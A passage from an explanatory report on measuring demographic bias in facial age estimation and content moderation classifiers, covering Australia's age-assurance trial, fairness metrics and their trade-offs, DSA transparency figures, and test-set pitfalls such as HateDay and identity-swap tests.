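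The type of photograph also affects the results. Biometric Update's *New ACCS evaluation of Yoti age estimation shows shows further accuracy gain* reports that a British certification body measured an average error of 1.05 years for Yoti's September 2024 model on 18-year-olds. The version submitted to NIST that month had an average error for 18- to 24-year-olds of 3.5 years on immigration portraits and 2.5 years on police mugshots. Biometric Update attributes the certifier's lower error to its use of mobile phone pictures. Although the age ranges also differ, disparities measured on official portraits may not carry over to selfies.

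### Australia's trial and the under-16 rules

Since December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. Beforehand, the government commissioned a trial of age checks that included Indigenous Australians. According to NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), the countries in NIST's regional comparison are all in Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, so the comparison can't show how well an algorithm works for Indigenous Australians.

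The Australian Government's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* concluded in 2025 that the systems performed broadly consistently across demographic groups, including Indigenous people. *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D*, the volume on age estimation, more cautiously described consistency as improving and said that under-representation of Indigenous people was still a challenge, which vendors were only beginning to address. The Conversation's *The 12 key findings of the age assurance technology trial* lists both the finding of broad consistency and an acknowledged shortage of data on Indigenous people. With so little data, a trial can miss a disparity that exists.

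The Guardian analysed the trial's data and reached a different conclusion. According to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, it found that the software was less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds. Young people from these groups were more likely to pass as old enough, and older people were more likely to be judged under age. Errors in both directions suggest a wider spread of estimates, as in group C, more than a simple shift.

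The trial had reported no significant evidence of systematic differences in error between skin tone groups. Both findings could be correct, because skin tone is a poor substitute for ancestry. Suppose a skin tone group contains 100 minors, of whom 90 have a 10 percent chance of passing and 10, all from one minority, have a 30 percent chance. The group's overall rate is 12 percent, which almost completely hides the minority's higher rate.

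Small shifts matter more when the age limit is 16. Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline* gives Yoti's own figure of 1.1 years for the average error at ages 13 to 17. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.4 years. With estimates that are right on average, 24 percent of 15-year-olds would pass a gate set at 16. If the software overestimated a group's age by half a year, 36 percent of the 15-year-olds in that group would pass. Setting the gate well above the limit is also less practical than it is for alcohol, because it would stop large numbers of 16- and 17-year-olds, many of whom have no driving licence to show instead.

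So far, weak enforcement seems to matter more than the accuracy of the software. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* that testers opened 50 accounts, giving their age as 16, and nine of ten platforms never asked for proof. A child who lies about their age would pass such a sign-up whatever their face looks like. In *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a study in which 85 percent of Australians aged 12 to 15 were still using social media six months after the rules began. Neither figure compares demographic groups or isolates the errors of age estimation, so they can't show which groups those errors would affect most if platforms checked everyone.

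### A different gate for each group

If the software overestimates group B's age by 1.5 years, a service could raise that group's gate from 25 to 26.5. The share of 17-year-olds in group B who pass would fall from 1.5 to 0.4 percent, and the gate would stop 84 percent of the group's 22-year-olds. Both figures would then match group A's. Subtracting 1.5 years from every estimate for group B and keeping the gate at 25 would have the same effect. Neither method requires new training pictures, so a developer can sometimes remove a disparity without changing the training data that caused it.

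A separate gate works less well for group C. The service would have to raise the gate to about 27.7 to let through only 0.4 percent of the group's 17-year-olds. It would then stop 28 percent of 30-year-olds in group C, compared with 5 percent in group A. The service can equalise one kind of error only by making the other more unequal. Equalising both requires more precise estimates, whether from better photographs, a better model or more training examples.

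One correction may not fit everyone in a group whose age estimates are shifted. Cognitec's results suggest that the shift can change direction with age, so a correction that suits 17-year-olds could make estimates worse for 45-year-olds, though this hardly matters when checking whether someone is 18. Groups are also mixed, since NIST's East Africa group combines Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania, and many people have parents from different regions.

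The service would also need to know which group each visitor belongs to. If it asks, a 17-year-old can name the group with the lowest gate. If software guesses from the face, a 22-year-old from group A could wrongly be assigned to group B, where the gate of 26.5 would raise their chance of being stopped from 84 to 93 percent. The commercial gender classifiers in the 2018 audit were least accurate for dark-skinned women, so guessing could fail most often for some of the people the correction is meant to help.

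The law may prohibit separate thresholds for different groups. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, although the state had statistics showing that young men were arrested more often for drink-driving. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. Neither the ruling nor the statute dealt with age estimation. Defenders of separate thresholds could reply that Oklahoma set different legal ages, whereas these would enforce the same legal age more accurately for everyone. A court might still object to a system that asks a woman for her passport but not a man of the same estimated age.

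European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin. The EU's new, temporary permission to process such data to correct bias is better suited to a developer testing and adjusting a model than to a website that would have to establish every visitor's ethnicity.

There is also a moral objection to correcting by group. Two people with the same estimated age would be treated differently because of a trait they did not choose, and being singled out can be humiliating even when the statistics are sound. But a shared threshold also treats people unequally, since it protects group B's children less than group A's and stops more of group A's young adults. Better measurements can't settle whether equal treatment means the same threshold or the same chance of an error, because that is a question about fairness. The case for a correction is stronger here than in many other uses of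 group statistics, because the correction is meant to bring the estimate closer to a fact about the person, not to predict how the person will behave.

A service can avoid asking users about their group by raising the gate for everyone until the worst-served group meets a chosen standard. A shared gate of 26.5 would pass 0.4 percent of group B's 17-year-olds and fewer than 0.1 percent of group A's. But it would also stop 93 percent of group A's 22-year-olds, and the groups would still have unequal errors. Replacing the age estimate with a yes-or-no classifier wouldn't help, because the classifier would still need a threshold. NIST tested such classifiers and found that they did no better than comparing an estimated age with a gate.

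Developers can also correct the shift inside the model. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that we should expect face software to respond to skin tone and many other features, such as cheekbones and eyebrows. A model with enough examples can learn how ageing looks in different faces, so visitors don't have to state their sex or ethnicity. The developer still needs this information about the people in the test pictures to check whether the correction works for each group.

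## Which numbers show a disparity

To check whether a classifier treats groups equally, or whether a correction has worked, a developer has to choose a measure to compare across groups. Several are in common use, and the same classifier can look equal by one and very unequal by another. It is best to choose the measure before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to find one that supports almost any conclusion.

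### The main measures

| Measure | Calculation for each group | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging rate | flagged items ÷ all items | Does the classifier flag one group's items more often? |
| False-positive rate | flagged harmless items ÷ all harmless items | Does a harmless item run a greater risk in one group? |
| False-negative rate | missed harmful items ÷ all harmful items | Does more of the harm get through in one group? |
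| Precision | flagged harmful items ÷ all flagged items | Is a flag more likely to be right in one group? |
| Calibration | harmful items with score s ÷ all items with score s, for every s | Does the same score mean the same risk in both groups? |
| Worst-group error | the highest error rate of any group | How badly does the classifier serve the group it serves worst? |

Flagging rates are the easiest numbers to compare because nobody has to decide which items are harmful. Researchers call equal flagging rates demographic parity or statistical parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this standard suitable for hiring or university admissions, where a law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Moderation is closer to predicting crime, because if a larger share of one group's comments is abusive, even a perfect classifier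 will flag a larger share of them.

A classifier can be calibrated for two groups and still have unequal precision between them. Suppose that in both groups, 60 percent of items scoring 0.6 and 90 percent of items scoring 0.9 are harmful. If most of group A's flagged items score 0.6 and most of group B's score 0.9, a larger share of group A's flagged items will be harmless.

Worst-group error is useful because a developer can't lower it by making the classifier worse for the other groups, for instance by deleting most of the larger group's training examples.

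An auditor can subtract one group's error rate from another's or divide the two. As with the age gates, the two methods can rank classifiers differently. Suppose one classifier flags 0.1 percent of harmless comments in group A and 0.4 percent in group B, while another flags 20 percent in group A and 26 percent in group B. The first has the larger ratio (4 compared with 1.3), but the second has the larger difference (6 percentage points compared with 0.3). For every million harmless comments from group B, the first wrongly flags 3,000 more than it would at group A's rate, and the second wrongly flags 60,000 more.

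Ratios also depend on which outcome the auditor counts. If a classifier misses 2 percent of the harmful content in one group and 4 percent in another, the ratio of the miss rates is 2, but the ratio of the detection rates, 98 and 96 percent, is only 1.02. The difference is 2 percentage points either way. Publishing both groups' rates lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

### Why the measures conflict

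The table shows a classifier with the same error rates for two groups that each post 10,000 comments. Only the base rates differ, at 1 and 10 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful comments flagged | 80 | 800 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 495 | 450 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Flagging rate | 5.75% | 12.5% |
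| Precision | 14% | 64% |

The classifier's error rates are the same for both groups, so they show no disparity. Its flagging rate shows a disparity against group B, whose comments it flags more often. Its precision shows a disparity against group A, because 86 percent of the flags on that group's comments are mistakes.

Making the flagging rates equal would create a new disparity. To flag 12.5 percent of group A's comments, the classifier would have to flag 1,250. At most 100 of those can be harmful, so it would flag at least 1,150 harmless ones, and group A's false-positive rate would rise to at least 11.6 percent.

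Chouldechova shows that precision and the two error rates are tied together by the base rate, p:

false-positive rate = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − precision) ÷ precision) × (1 − false-negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, their false-positive and false-negative rates can't both be equal. Raising group A's precision to 64 percent without missing more harmful comments would require a false-positive rate of 0.45 percent, at most a tenth of group B's. Lowering group B's precision to 14 percent instead would mean flagging 55 percent of its harmless comments. All three measures can be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal, no flag is wrong, or the classifier catches no harmful comments.

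This result settled part of a dispute about COMPAS, software that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims were correct, because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the data reoffended, and with those different rates, high-risk ratings that were equally likely to be right for both groups had to produce different error rates.

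Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, with no threshold involved. They consider three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated in each group.
2. Harmless items have the same average score in both groups.
3. Harmful items have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the scores predict perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Call the average score of harmful items x and that of harmless items y. In a calibrated group, the average score of all items equals the base rate, so

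p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

If x is 0.8 and y is 0.1, p must be 1/3, so two groups with these averages must have the same base rate. Other values of x and y also allow only one base rate, except x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judgements as well as to software.

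Base rates in moderation do differ. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) came with a public dataset of 1.8 million online comments. Annotators judged 8 percent of all the comments toxic, compared with 13.7 percent of those that mention women and 28.4 percent of those that mention gay or lesbian people. These base rates depend on the annotators' labels, as does every measure in the first table except the flagging rate.

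The theorems show that some measure has to differ between groups, but not which one or by how much. They therefore don't justify every gap, and a service can still choose which errors to equalise. If it deletes posts automatically, the two error rates matter most. If moderators review every flag, calibration matters more, because moderators have a reason to treat groups differently when the same score means different things for each group.

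### Measures without a threshold

Customers of a moderation service choose different thresholds, so Borkan and colleagues designed five measures that use only the scores. The measures compare comments that mention a group with all other comments, called the background. In the table, P is the probability that the first of two randomly chosen comments scores higher than the second.

| Measure | Formula | Problem it detects |
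|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(toxic, group > harmless, group) | The classifier can't tell toxic from harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | P(toxic, background > harmless, group) | Harmless comments about the group score too high, which leads to false positives |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | P(toxic, group > harmless, background) | Toxic comments about the group score too low, which leads to false negatives |
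| Negative average equality gap | ½ − P(harmless, background > harmless, group) | Scores for harmless comments about the group are shifted |
| Positive average equality gap | ½ − P(toxic, background > toxic, group) | Scores for toxic comments about the group are shifted |

The three AUCs are 1 at best. The two gaps run from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means no overall shift.

The same team had earlier proposed a single measure, pinned AUC. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, lists it alongside the false-positive equality difference, the sum of gaps that Dixon and colleagues used for their identity words. According to Borkan and colleagues, pinned AUC is unreliable when the share of toxic comments varies between groups, and one problem can mask another in a single number.

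The table compares the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier, using the new measures on artificial sentences. Jigsaw had corrected the sixth version by adding harmless examples to its training data.

| Word | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, sixth version | Negative gap, first version | Negative gap, sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
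| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

In the first version, a harmless sentence with the word "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it 57 percent of the time. The correction reduced this to 9 percent. But the negative gap for "gay" hardly changed. The gap was 0.47 after the correction, which means that a harmless sentence with the word still scored higher than a harmless sentence without it 97 percent of the time. This does little harm if a service sets its threshold above the scores of nearly all harmless sentences, but a service with a low threshold will flag harmless sentences about gay people before other harmless sentences.

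The disparities were larger on real comments than on artificial sentences. The sixth version did better than the earlier one on comments of fewer than 100 characters, for which Jigsaw had added the most examples, but results over all comments changed little. Even on short comments, results did not improve for some groups, including Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. This supports the idea that the make-up of the corpus matters, although the two versions may have differed in other ways.

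The five measures can also miss a disparity. If scores vary more for one group but those of toxic and harmless comments still don't overlap, all five can look nearly perfect. A service would still make more mistakes about that group if its threshold fell inside the wider range of scores. Threshold-free measures help a developer compare models, but a service also needs to measure error rates at the threshold it uses.

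### How much of a gap is chance

An error rate measured on a sample differs from the true rate by chance. The typical size of this difference, the standard error, is

√(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)

For a false-positive rate, n is the number of harmless items from the group. With a rate of 5 percent and 200 items, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95 percent margin is about twice that, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 8 percent.

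Comparing two groups takes more data because both rates are uncertain. The number of items needed from each group is roughly

7.85 × (r₁ × (1 − r₁) + r₂ × (1 − r₂)) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the true rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. To tell 5 percent from 7 percent, an auditor needs about 2,200 harmless items per group.

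Measuring false-negative rates takes much more labelling than measuring false-positive rates because harm is rare. Distinguishing a 20 percent rate from a 25 percent rate takes about 1,100 harmful items per group. If 2 percent of comments are harmful, an auditor has to label about 55,000 random comments from each group to find that many. The auditor can search for harmful comments instead, but the measured rate then applies only to the kind of harm the search finds.

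All these figures are valid only if the items are independent. Many comments by one author carry less information than the same number by different authors, as with ratings by one annotator. Thousands of test sentences built from a few dozen templates may carry little more information than the templates.

When an audit compares many groups, chance alone produces what looks like a disparity. Suppose ten groups all have a true false-positive rate of 5 percent, and an auditor tests 200 harmless items from each. On average, the highest and lowest measured rates will be nearly 5 percentage points apart. The highest will typically be above 7 percent, more than twice the lowest. Worst-group error has the same problem, because the group with the highest measured rate tends to be one whose rate was raised by chance.

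Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising disparities across many groups, including the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates. In their simulations, all six exaggerated the true disparity, and the exaggeration grew as the researchers divided the same 5,000 people into more groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a classifier is less fair across languages than across age brackets merely because there are more languages.

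For the variance of the groups' rates, the exaggeration has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting the last term corrects this. If the measured rates of the ten groups have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, their variance is 6.25. Subtracting the average squared standard error, about 2.4, leaves a variance of about 3.85, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set the estimate to zero.

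A common way to calculate a margin of error for this estimate is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing one and repeats the calculation on each. The redrawing adds about as much noise as the original sampling did, so the variance again comes out too high. The three researchers therefore subtract nearly twice as much from the result for each new sample, which they call double correction.

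The simulation used 100 groups averaging 50 people each. When the groups truly differed, 95 percent intervals for the uncorrected variance contained the true value only 10 to 15 percent of the time. Subtracting once raised this to 60 to 68 percent, and double correction raised it to 93 to 95 percent.

The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict high incomes, then compared the share of high earners it correctly identified in each of five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected variance indicated a clear disparity by both race and age. After double correction, the data were also consistent with zero disparity. They could not rule out a large disparity either, because the smallest age group made up only 0.1 percent of the test data.

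A variance also doesn't show which group has the problem, and the paper has no similar correction for the gap between the best and worst groups. An auditor can still simulate groups with identical rates and the same sample sizes as the real ones, then check whether the real gap is larger than most of the simulated gaps. Leaving out small groups would make the numbers more stable, but it would hide the results for the people we know least about.

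### What researchers measure

Many studies of hate speech classifiers don't compare groups. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of the 56 (35.7 percent) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

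When researchers compare groups, the choice of measure can determine the result. Achara and Chhabra tested four commercial moderation services: OpenAI's, Perspective, Google's Natural Language API and Clarifai's. They used comments from Jigsaw's collection, grouped by the gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation they mention, and 1,147 Reddit comments, grouped by political leaning. For each attribute, they compared two groups, such as comments that mention heterosexual people and comments that mention any other orientation.

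They measured differences in flagging rates, first for all comments and then only for those that another model had rated as negative towards the group. OpenAI's service had the largest gaps, at 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. All four services had their largest gaps for sexual orientation. Google's service had very small gaps and looked the fairest.

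These results are weak evidence of unequal errors. In the full Jigsaw collection, annotators labeled as toxic 22.8 percent of comments mentioning heterosexual people and 28.4 percent of those mentioning gay or lesbian people. A classifier that agreed with every label would therefore flag the two groups of comments at rates 5.6 percentage points apart. Part of OpenAI's 13.2-point gap may come from a similar difference, but the study's measure can't separate that part from mistakes. The figures also have no margins of error.

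A classifier can also score well on this measure and be useless as a filter. Achara and Chhabra included a baseline that labels comments at random, and it was almost perfectly fair by this measure. Google's service scored close to that baseline. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, the same service flagged more than half of the harmless comments, so its small gaps may mean only that it flags many comments from everyone.

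The size of the gaps also depended on the threshold. When Achara and Chhabra raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, the gaps shrank for Perspective and grew for Google's service. A service that flags nearly everything or nearly nothing can have only a small gap between groups, and changing the threshold can move it towards or away from either extreme.

For OpenAI's service, the ethnicity gap was 10.4 points among comments that mention both gender and ethnicity, twice the gap among comments that mention only ethnicity. The gender gap was 3.5 points among comments that mention both traits, compared with 7.4 points among those that mention only gender. A classifier can therefore look fair for each trait separately and still treat some combinations unequally.

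### What large platforms have to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the accuracy of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break the figures down by official EU language. Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common template to report accuracy, precision and recall (the share of harmful items that the system catches). The first reports in this format cover the second half of 2025 and were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

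The overall figures come from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). The last column of the table, calculated from the other three, gives the share of items that must have been harmful if a platform's figures all describe the same set of items.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
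| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 2% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

Accuracy means little when harmful content is rare. Facebook's systems missed 48 percent of harmful items, yet their accuracy rounds to 100 percent because nearly everything people post is harmless. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 percent for users' posts and 99.96 percent for advertisements.

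The platforms also can't all be counting the same thing. TikTok's figures are possible only if almost every item counted was harmful, so they can't describe all uploads, and they give little idea of how often the system flags an ordinary video. Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy can't all come from one set of items, because that precision and recall would mean an accuracy of at least 89 percent. Perhaps the company averaged results from several systems or countries.

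Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), all from Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that neither the act nor the template defines what a platform should calculate accuracy from. A platform could have reviewers recheck a random sample of its decisions. It could also count every decision that nobody successfully appealed as correct, which is cheaper, but then granting fewer appeals would raise its reported accuracy.

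Measuring accuracy by successful appeals can even reverse a disparity. Suppose that 5 percent of the posts a platform removes from each of two groups are harmless, and that the platform restores every harmless post whose removal is appealed. If one group appeals 40 percent of its wrongful removals and the other appeals 10 percent, the platform will report accuracies of 98 and 99.5 percent. The group that appeals less will seem better served, although a larger share of its wrongly removed posts stays deleted.

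Appeals can still show a platform's minimum error rate. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a platform that reverses 47,000 of a million removals has an error rate of at least 4.7 percent, provided it reversed them because they were mistakes. They warn that their method can't assess discrimination. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the act, but this isn't the error rate for all moderation decisions.

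The breakdown by language is incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven and LinkedIn covered 22, although LinkedIn is listed elsewhere in the paper as reporting by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. A country's figures combine all the languages its residents use, so they can hide a high error rate for a minority language.

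Even complete reports would leave out most of what is needed to compare groups. The template doesn't require false-positive rates, or results by the group that a post mentions or targets. The EU's official languages don't include Arabic, Turkish or Romani, which many residents speak, so a platform could make far more mistakes in those languages without having to disclose it. Figures for English as a whole would also hide a higher error rate for African American English.

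## Test data and group labels that can mislead

An auditor can choose a suitable measure, calculate it correctly and still get the wrong answer. The test items may differ from those the classifier processes in use, or the items about one group may be harder to classify than those about another. Often the auditor doesn't know which items belong to which group.

### Testing on a random day of Twitter

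A test set that developers draw at random from their own corpus has the same gaps as the training set. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of crude insults against a group and 20 percent of veiled ones. If 95 percent of the harmful examples in the corpus are crude, the measured false-negative rate is about 9 percent. If half of the real abuse is veiled, the true rate is 42.5 percent. A larger test set from the same corpus would make the measured rate more precise but no closer to the true one.

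To build the *HateDay* test set, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with nearly all the tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, about 375 million. They drew 20,000 at random in each of eight languages, and another 20,000 from each of four countries: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. On average, only 0.7 percent of the tweets were hateful.

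The team ran Perspective, several open classifiers and two small language models on these tweets, on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck. They compared average precision, which measures how close to the top hateful tweets appear when a classifier ranks all tweets by score. To calculate it, the researcher goes down the ranking, works out at each hateful tweet what share of the tweets so far are hateful, and averages these shares. If the hateful tweets rank first, fourth and tenth, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and average precision is 60 percent.

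Overall, average precision was 87.2 percent on HateCheck, 40 percent on the academic datasets and 9.4 percent on the random tweets. The table shows Perspective's results, with 95 percent margins of error for the random tweets.

| Language | HateCheck | Academic datasets | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 96.9% | 40.1% | 37.7% ± 6.0 |
| Spanish | 96.0% | 50.9% | 34.1% ± 6.2 |
| German | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% ± 4.4 |
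| Portuguese | 94.6% | 30.9% | 14.5% ± 6.9 |
| Indonesian | not available | 65.5% | 11.1% ± 5.9 |
| Arabic | 89.6% | 18.7% | 10.2% ± 5.6 |
| English | 95.1% | 52.9% or 58.9% (the paper gives both) | 10.1% ± 3.5 |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | not available | 31.4% | 6.5% ± 3.8 |

On the random tweets, Perspective worked best in French, and English was among its worst languages. An auditor who relied on the academic datasets would instead have concluded that it worked best in Indonesian and much better in English than in French.

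Tonneau and colleagues report that the best models averaged 23.1 percent for the five European languages and 9.3 percent for the other three. French and Spanish account for much of this difference, since the models scored no better on English than on Arabic or Indonesian.

Part of the drop in average precision from curated to random data comes from how the measure works. As *Metrics reloaded* (2022) explains, a classifier that scores items at random has an average precision equal to the share of harmful items. That would be 0.7 percent on the random tweets, but about 77 percent on the HateCheck templates that Wang and Song used, because 325 of those 421 are hateful. The low scores still matter to a platform, because hate is rare there too.

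The rarity of hateful tweets also complicates comparisons between languages. If a classifier had the same error rates in both languages, its flags would be right less often in the Indonesian sample, where 0.3 percent of tweets are hateful, than in the German one, where 1 percent are. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) advises against comparing groups by the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision measures, because it can favour groups with higher base rates.

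Another of the team's results depends less on base rates. If moderators reviewed the 10 percent of tweets with the highest scores, they would find 70 to 90 percent of the hate in most of the languages and countries, but only 40 percent in Turkish, so people targeted in Turkish do seem to get less protection. Moderators would have to review 5.1 million tweets a day in English alone. If they reviewed only the top 1 percent, they would find 20 to 40 percent of the hate in most samples.

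Classifiers tended to work better in languages and countries where the targets covered by academic datasets more closely matched the targets of real hate, with a correlation of 0.76. In German, for example, 66 percent of the hate targeted political groups, which academic datasets often neglect. The number of labelled examples available in a language or country did not explain how well classifiers worked there. These findings support the view that the content of a corpus matters more than its size.

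But the correlation rests on only 12 samples, and performance was measured by average precision, which tends to rise with the share of hateful tweets. India had both a close match and the highest share, 1.7 percent, which would raise its score anyway. Scores also depend on how hate is defined. HateCheck's definition doesn't list political groups as protected, so a classifier that followed it correctly would miss most of what the team counted as hate in German.

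The samples contained few hateful tweets, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India, and all came from one platform on one day. The classifiers tested date from 2024 or earlier, and platforms may have better private classifiers.

### Why equal performance is not proof of fairness

Even a perfectly representative test set can mislead an auditor who expects a fair classifier to perform equally well for every group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine this expectation in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. A disaggregated evaluation reports a classifier's performance separately for each group. If the best achievable error rate is 10 percent for group A and 4 percent for group B, a classifier with a 10 percent error rate for both looks fair, although it serves group B much worse than it could.

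Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows show what influences what, to work out which differences to expect. In a diagram they call label shift, an arrow runs from whether an item is harmful to its contents, such as its words. A two-headed arrow links harm and group because an unmeasured factor makes harm more common in one group. No arrow links the group directly to the contents. This diagram would describe online abuse if attackers used the same stock insults against two groups but attacked one more often.

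Under label shift, any classifier that sees only the text has the same false-positive and false-negative rates for both groups. Its precision and overall accuracy can still differ between the groups because their base rates differ.

Telling the classifier which group a comment concerns makes it more accurate but can make the error rates unequal. Suppose that 1 percent of comments about group A and 10 percent of those about group B are harmful, and that the words of a new comment are ten times as likely in a harmful comment as in a harmless one. The probability of harm is then 9 percent if the comment is about group A and 53 percent if it is about group B. The most accurate classifier flags comments whose probability of harm is above 50 percent, so it flags this one only if it is about group B. It will therefore flag a larger share of the harmless comments about group B and miss a smaller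 share of the harmful ones.

In another diagram, harm is equally common in both groups but takes different forms, as when people attack one group mostly through veiled insults. Even the best possible classifier can then have unequal error rates. This is the same problem as the unequal noise Chen and colleagues described.

To check whether a known difference between groups explains a gap, the team reweights the test data:

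M = performance on all test items, weighted so that their mix matches the group's

T = the group's actual performance − M

For example, suppose 5 percent of all test items are harmful, and a classifier correctly labels 80 percent of the harmful items and 95 percent of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy is 94.25 percent. For one group, 20 percent of the items are harmful and accuracy is only 90 percent. To match that mix, the auditor counts each harmful item four times and each harmless one about 0.84 times. M is then 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 95 = 92 percent, and T is 90 − 92 = −2 points. The higher share of harmful items explains 2.25 points of the 4.25-point gap, but not the other 2.

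A classifier may still need improvement when T is zero. If one group uses more slang and the classifier handles everyone's slang badly, the gap will disappear when the groups are matched on the amount of slang. Yet the developer might have closed the original gap by collecting more examples of slang. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish gaps caused by such poor training from gaps that would remain with the best possible model.

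### When selection depends on both harm and group

The reweighting assumes that the test items represent the target population. Suppose instead that an auditor builds the test set from user reports, and that members of group B report less abuse because they distrust the platform. The table covers 1,000 comments about each group, all of which received the same score. The test set includes half of the harmful comments about group A but only a tenth of those about group B. It also includes a tenth of the harmless comments about each group.

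| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments among the 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Harmful comments in the test set | 150 | 30 |
| Harmless comments in the test set | 70 | 70 |
| Apparent risk at this score | 68% | 30% |
| True risk at this score | 30% | 30% |

The auditor would conclude that the same score means more than twice the risk for group A, although the risks are equal. The false-positive and false-negative rates would still be correct here, because the harmful and harmless comments in the test data were each sampled at random. If people report mainly the crudest abuse, the false-negative rates will be wrong as well.

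Pfohl and colleagues show that some kinds of selection do less damage. If selection depends only on an item's contents, or only on its group, the best model trained on the selected data still gives accurate probabilities for every group in the full population, as long as the model has the group as an input. If selection depends only on whether items are harmful, the probabilities are wrong in the same way for every group. If it depends on both harm and group, as in the table, the probabilities can be wrong in different ways for different groups.

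An auditor can't tell from the test set alone which case applies, so they have to make an explicit assumption about how items entered it, preferably supported by outside evidence such as a survey of who reports abuse. It also helps to repeat the calculation under several plausible assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes.

These results are about ideal models and assume correct labels. The team confirmed the main patterns on simulated data and explored the method on Californian census records, but did not use moderation data.

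### Giving every group the same sentences

Test data can also mislead when groups appear in different kinds of test items. An auditor can prevent this with an identity-swap test, which changes only the group named in a sentence. Wang and Song used one on the four language models discussed earlier, which missed hate against women. Each model had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on HateCheck, so the usual summary figure did not reveal a problem.

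For each group, Wang and Song calculated an excess error:

excess error = average over all templates of (error for the group − average error for the other six groups)

The error is 1 if the model misclassifies the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women and subtracts 1/6 from the sum for each other group. The researchers averaged over the 325 hateful templates to compare false negatives and over the 96 harmless ones to compare false positives.

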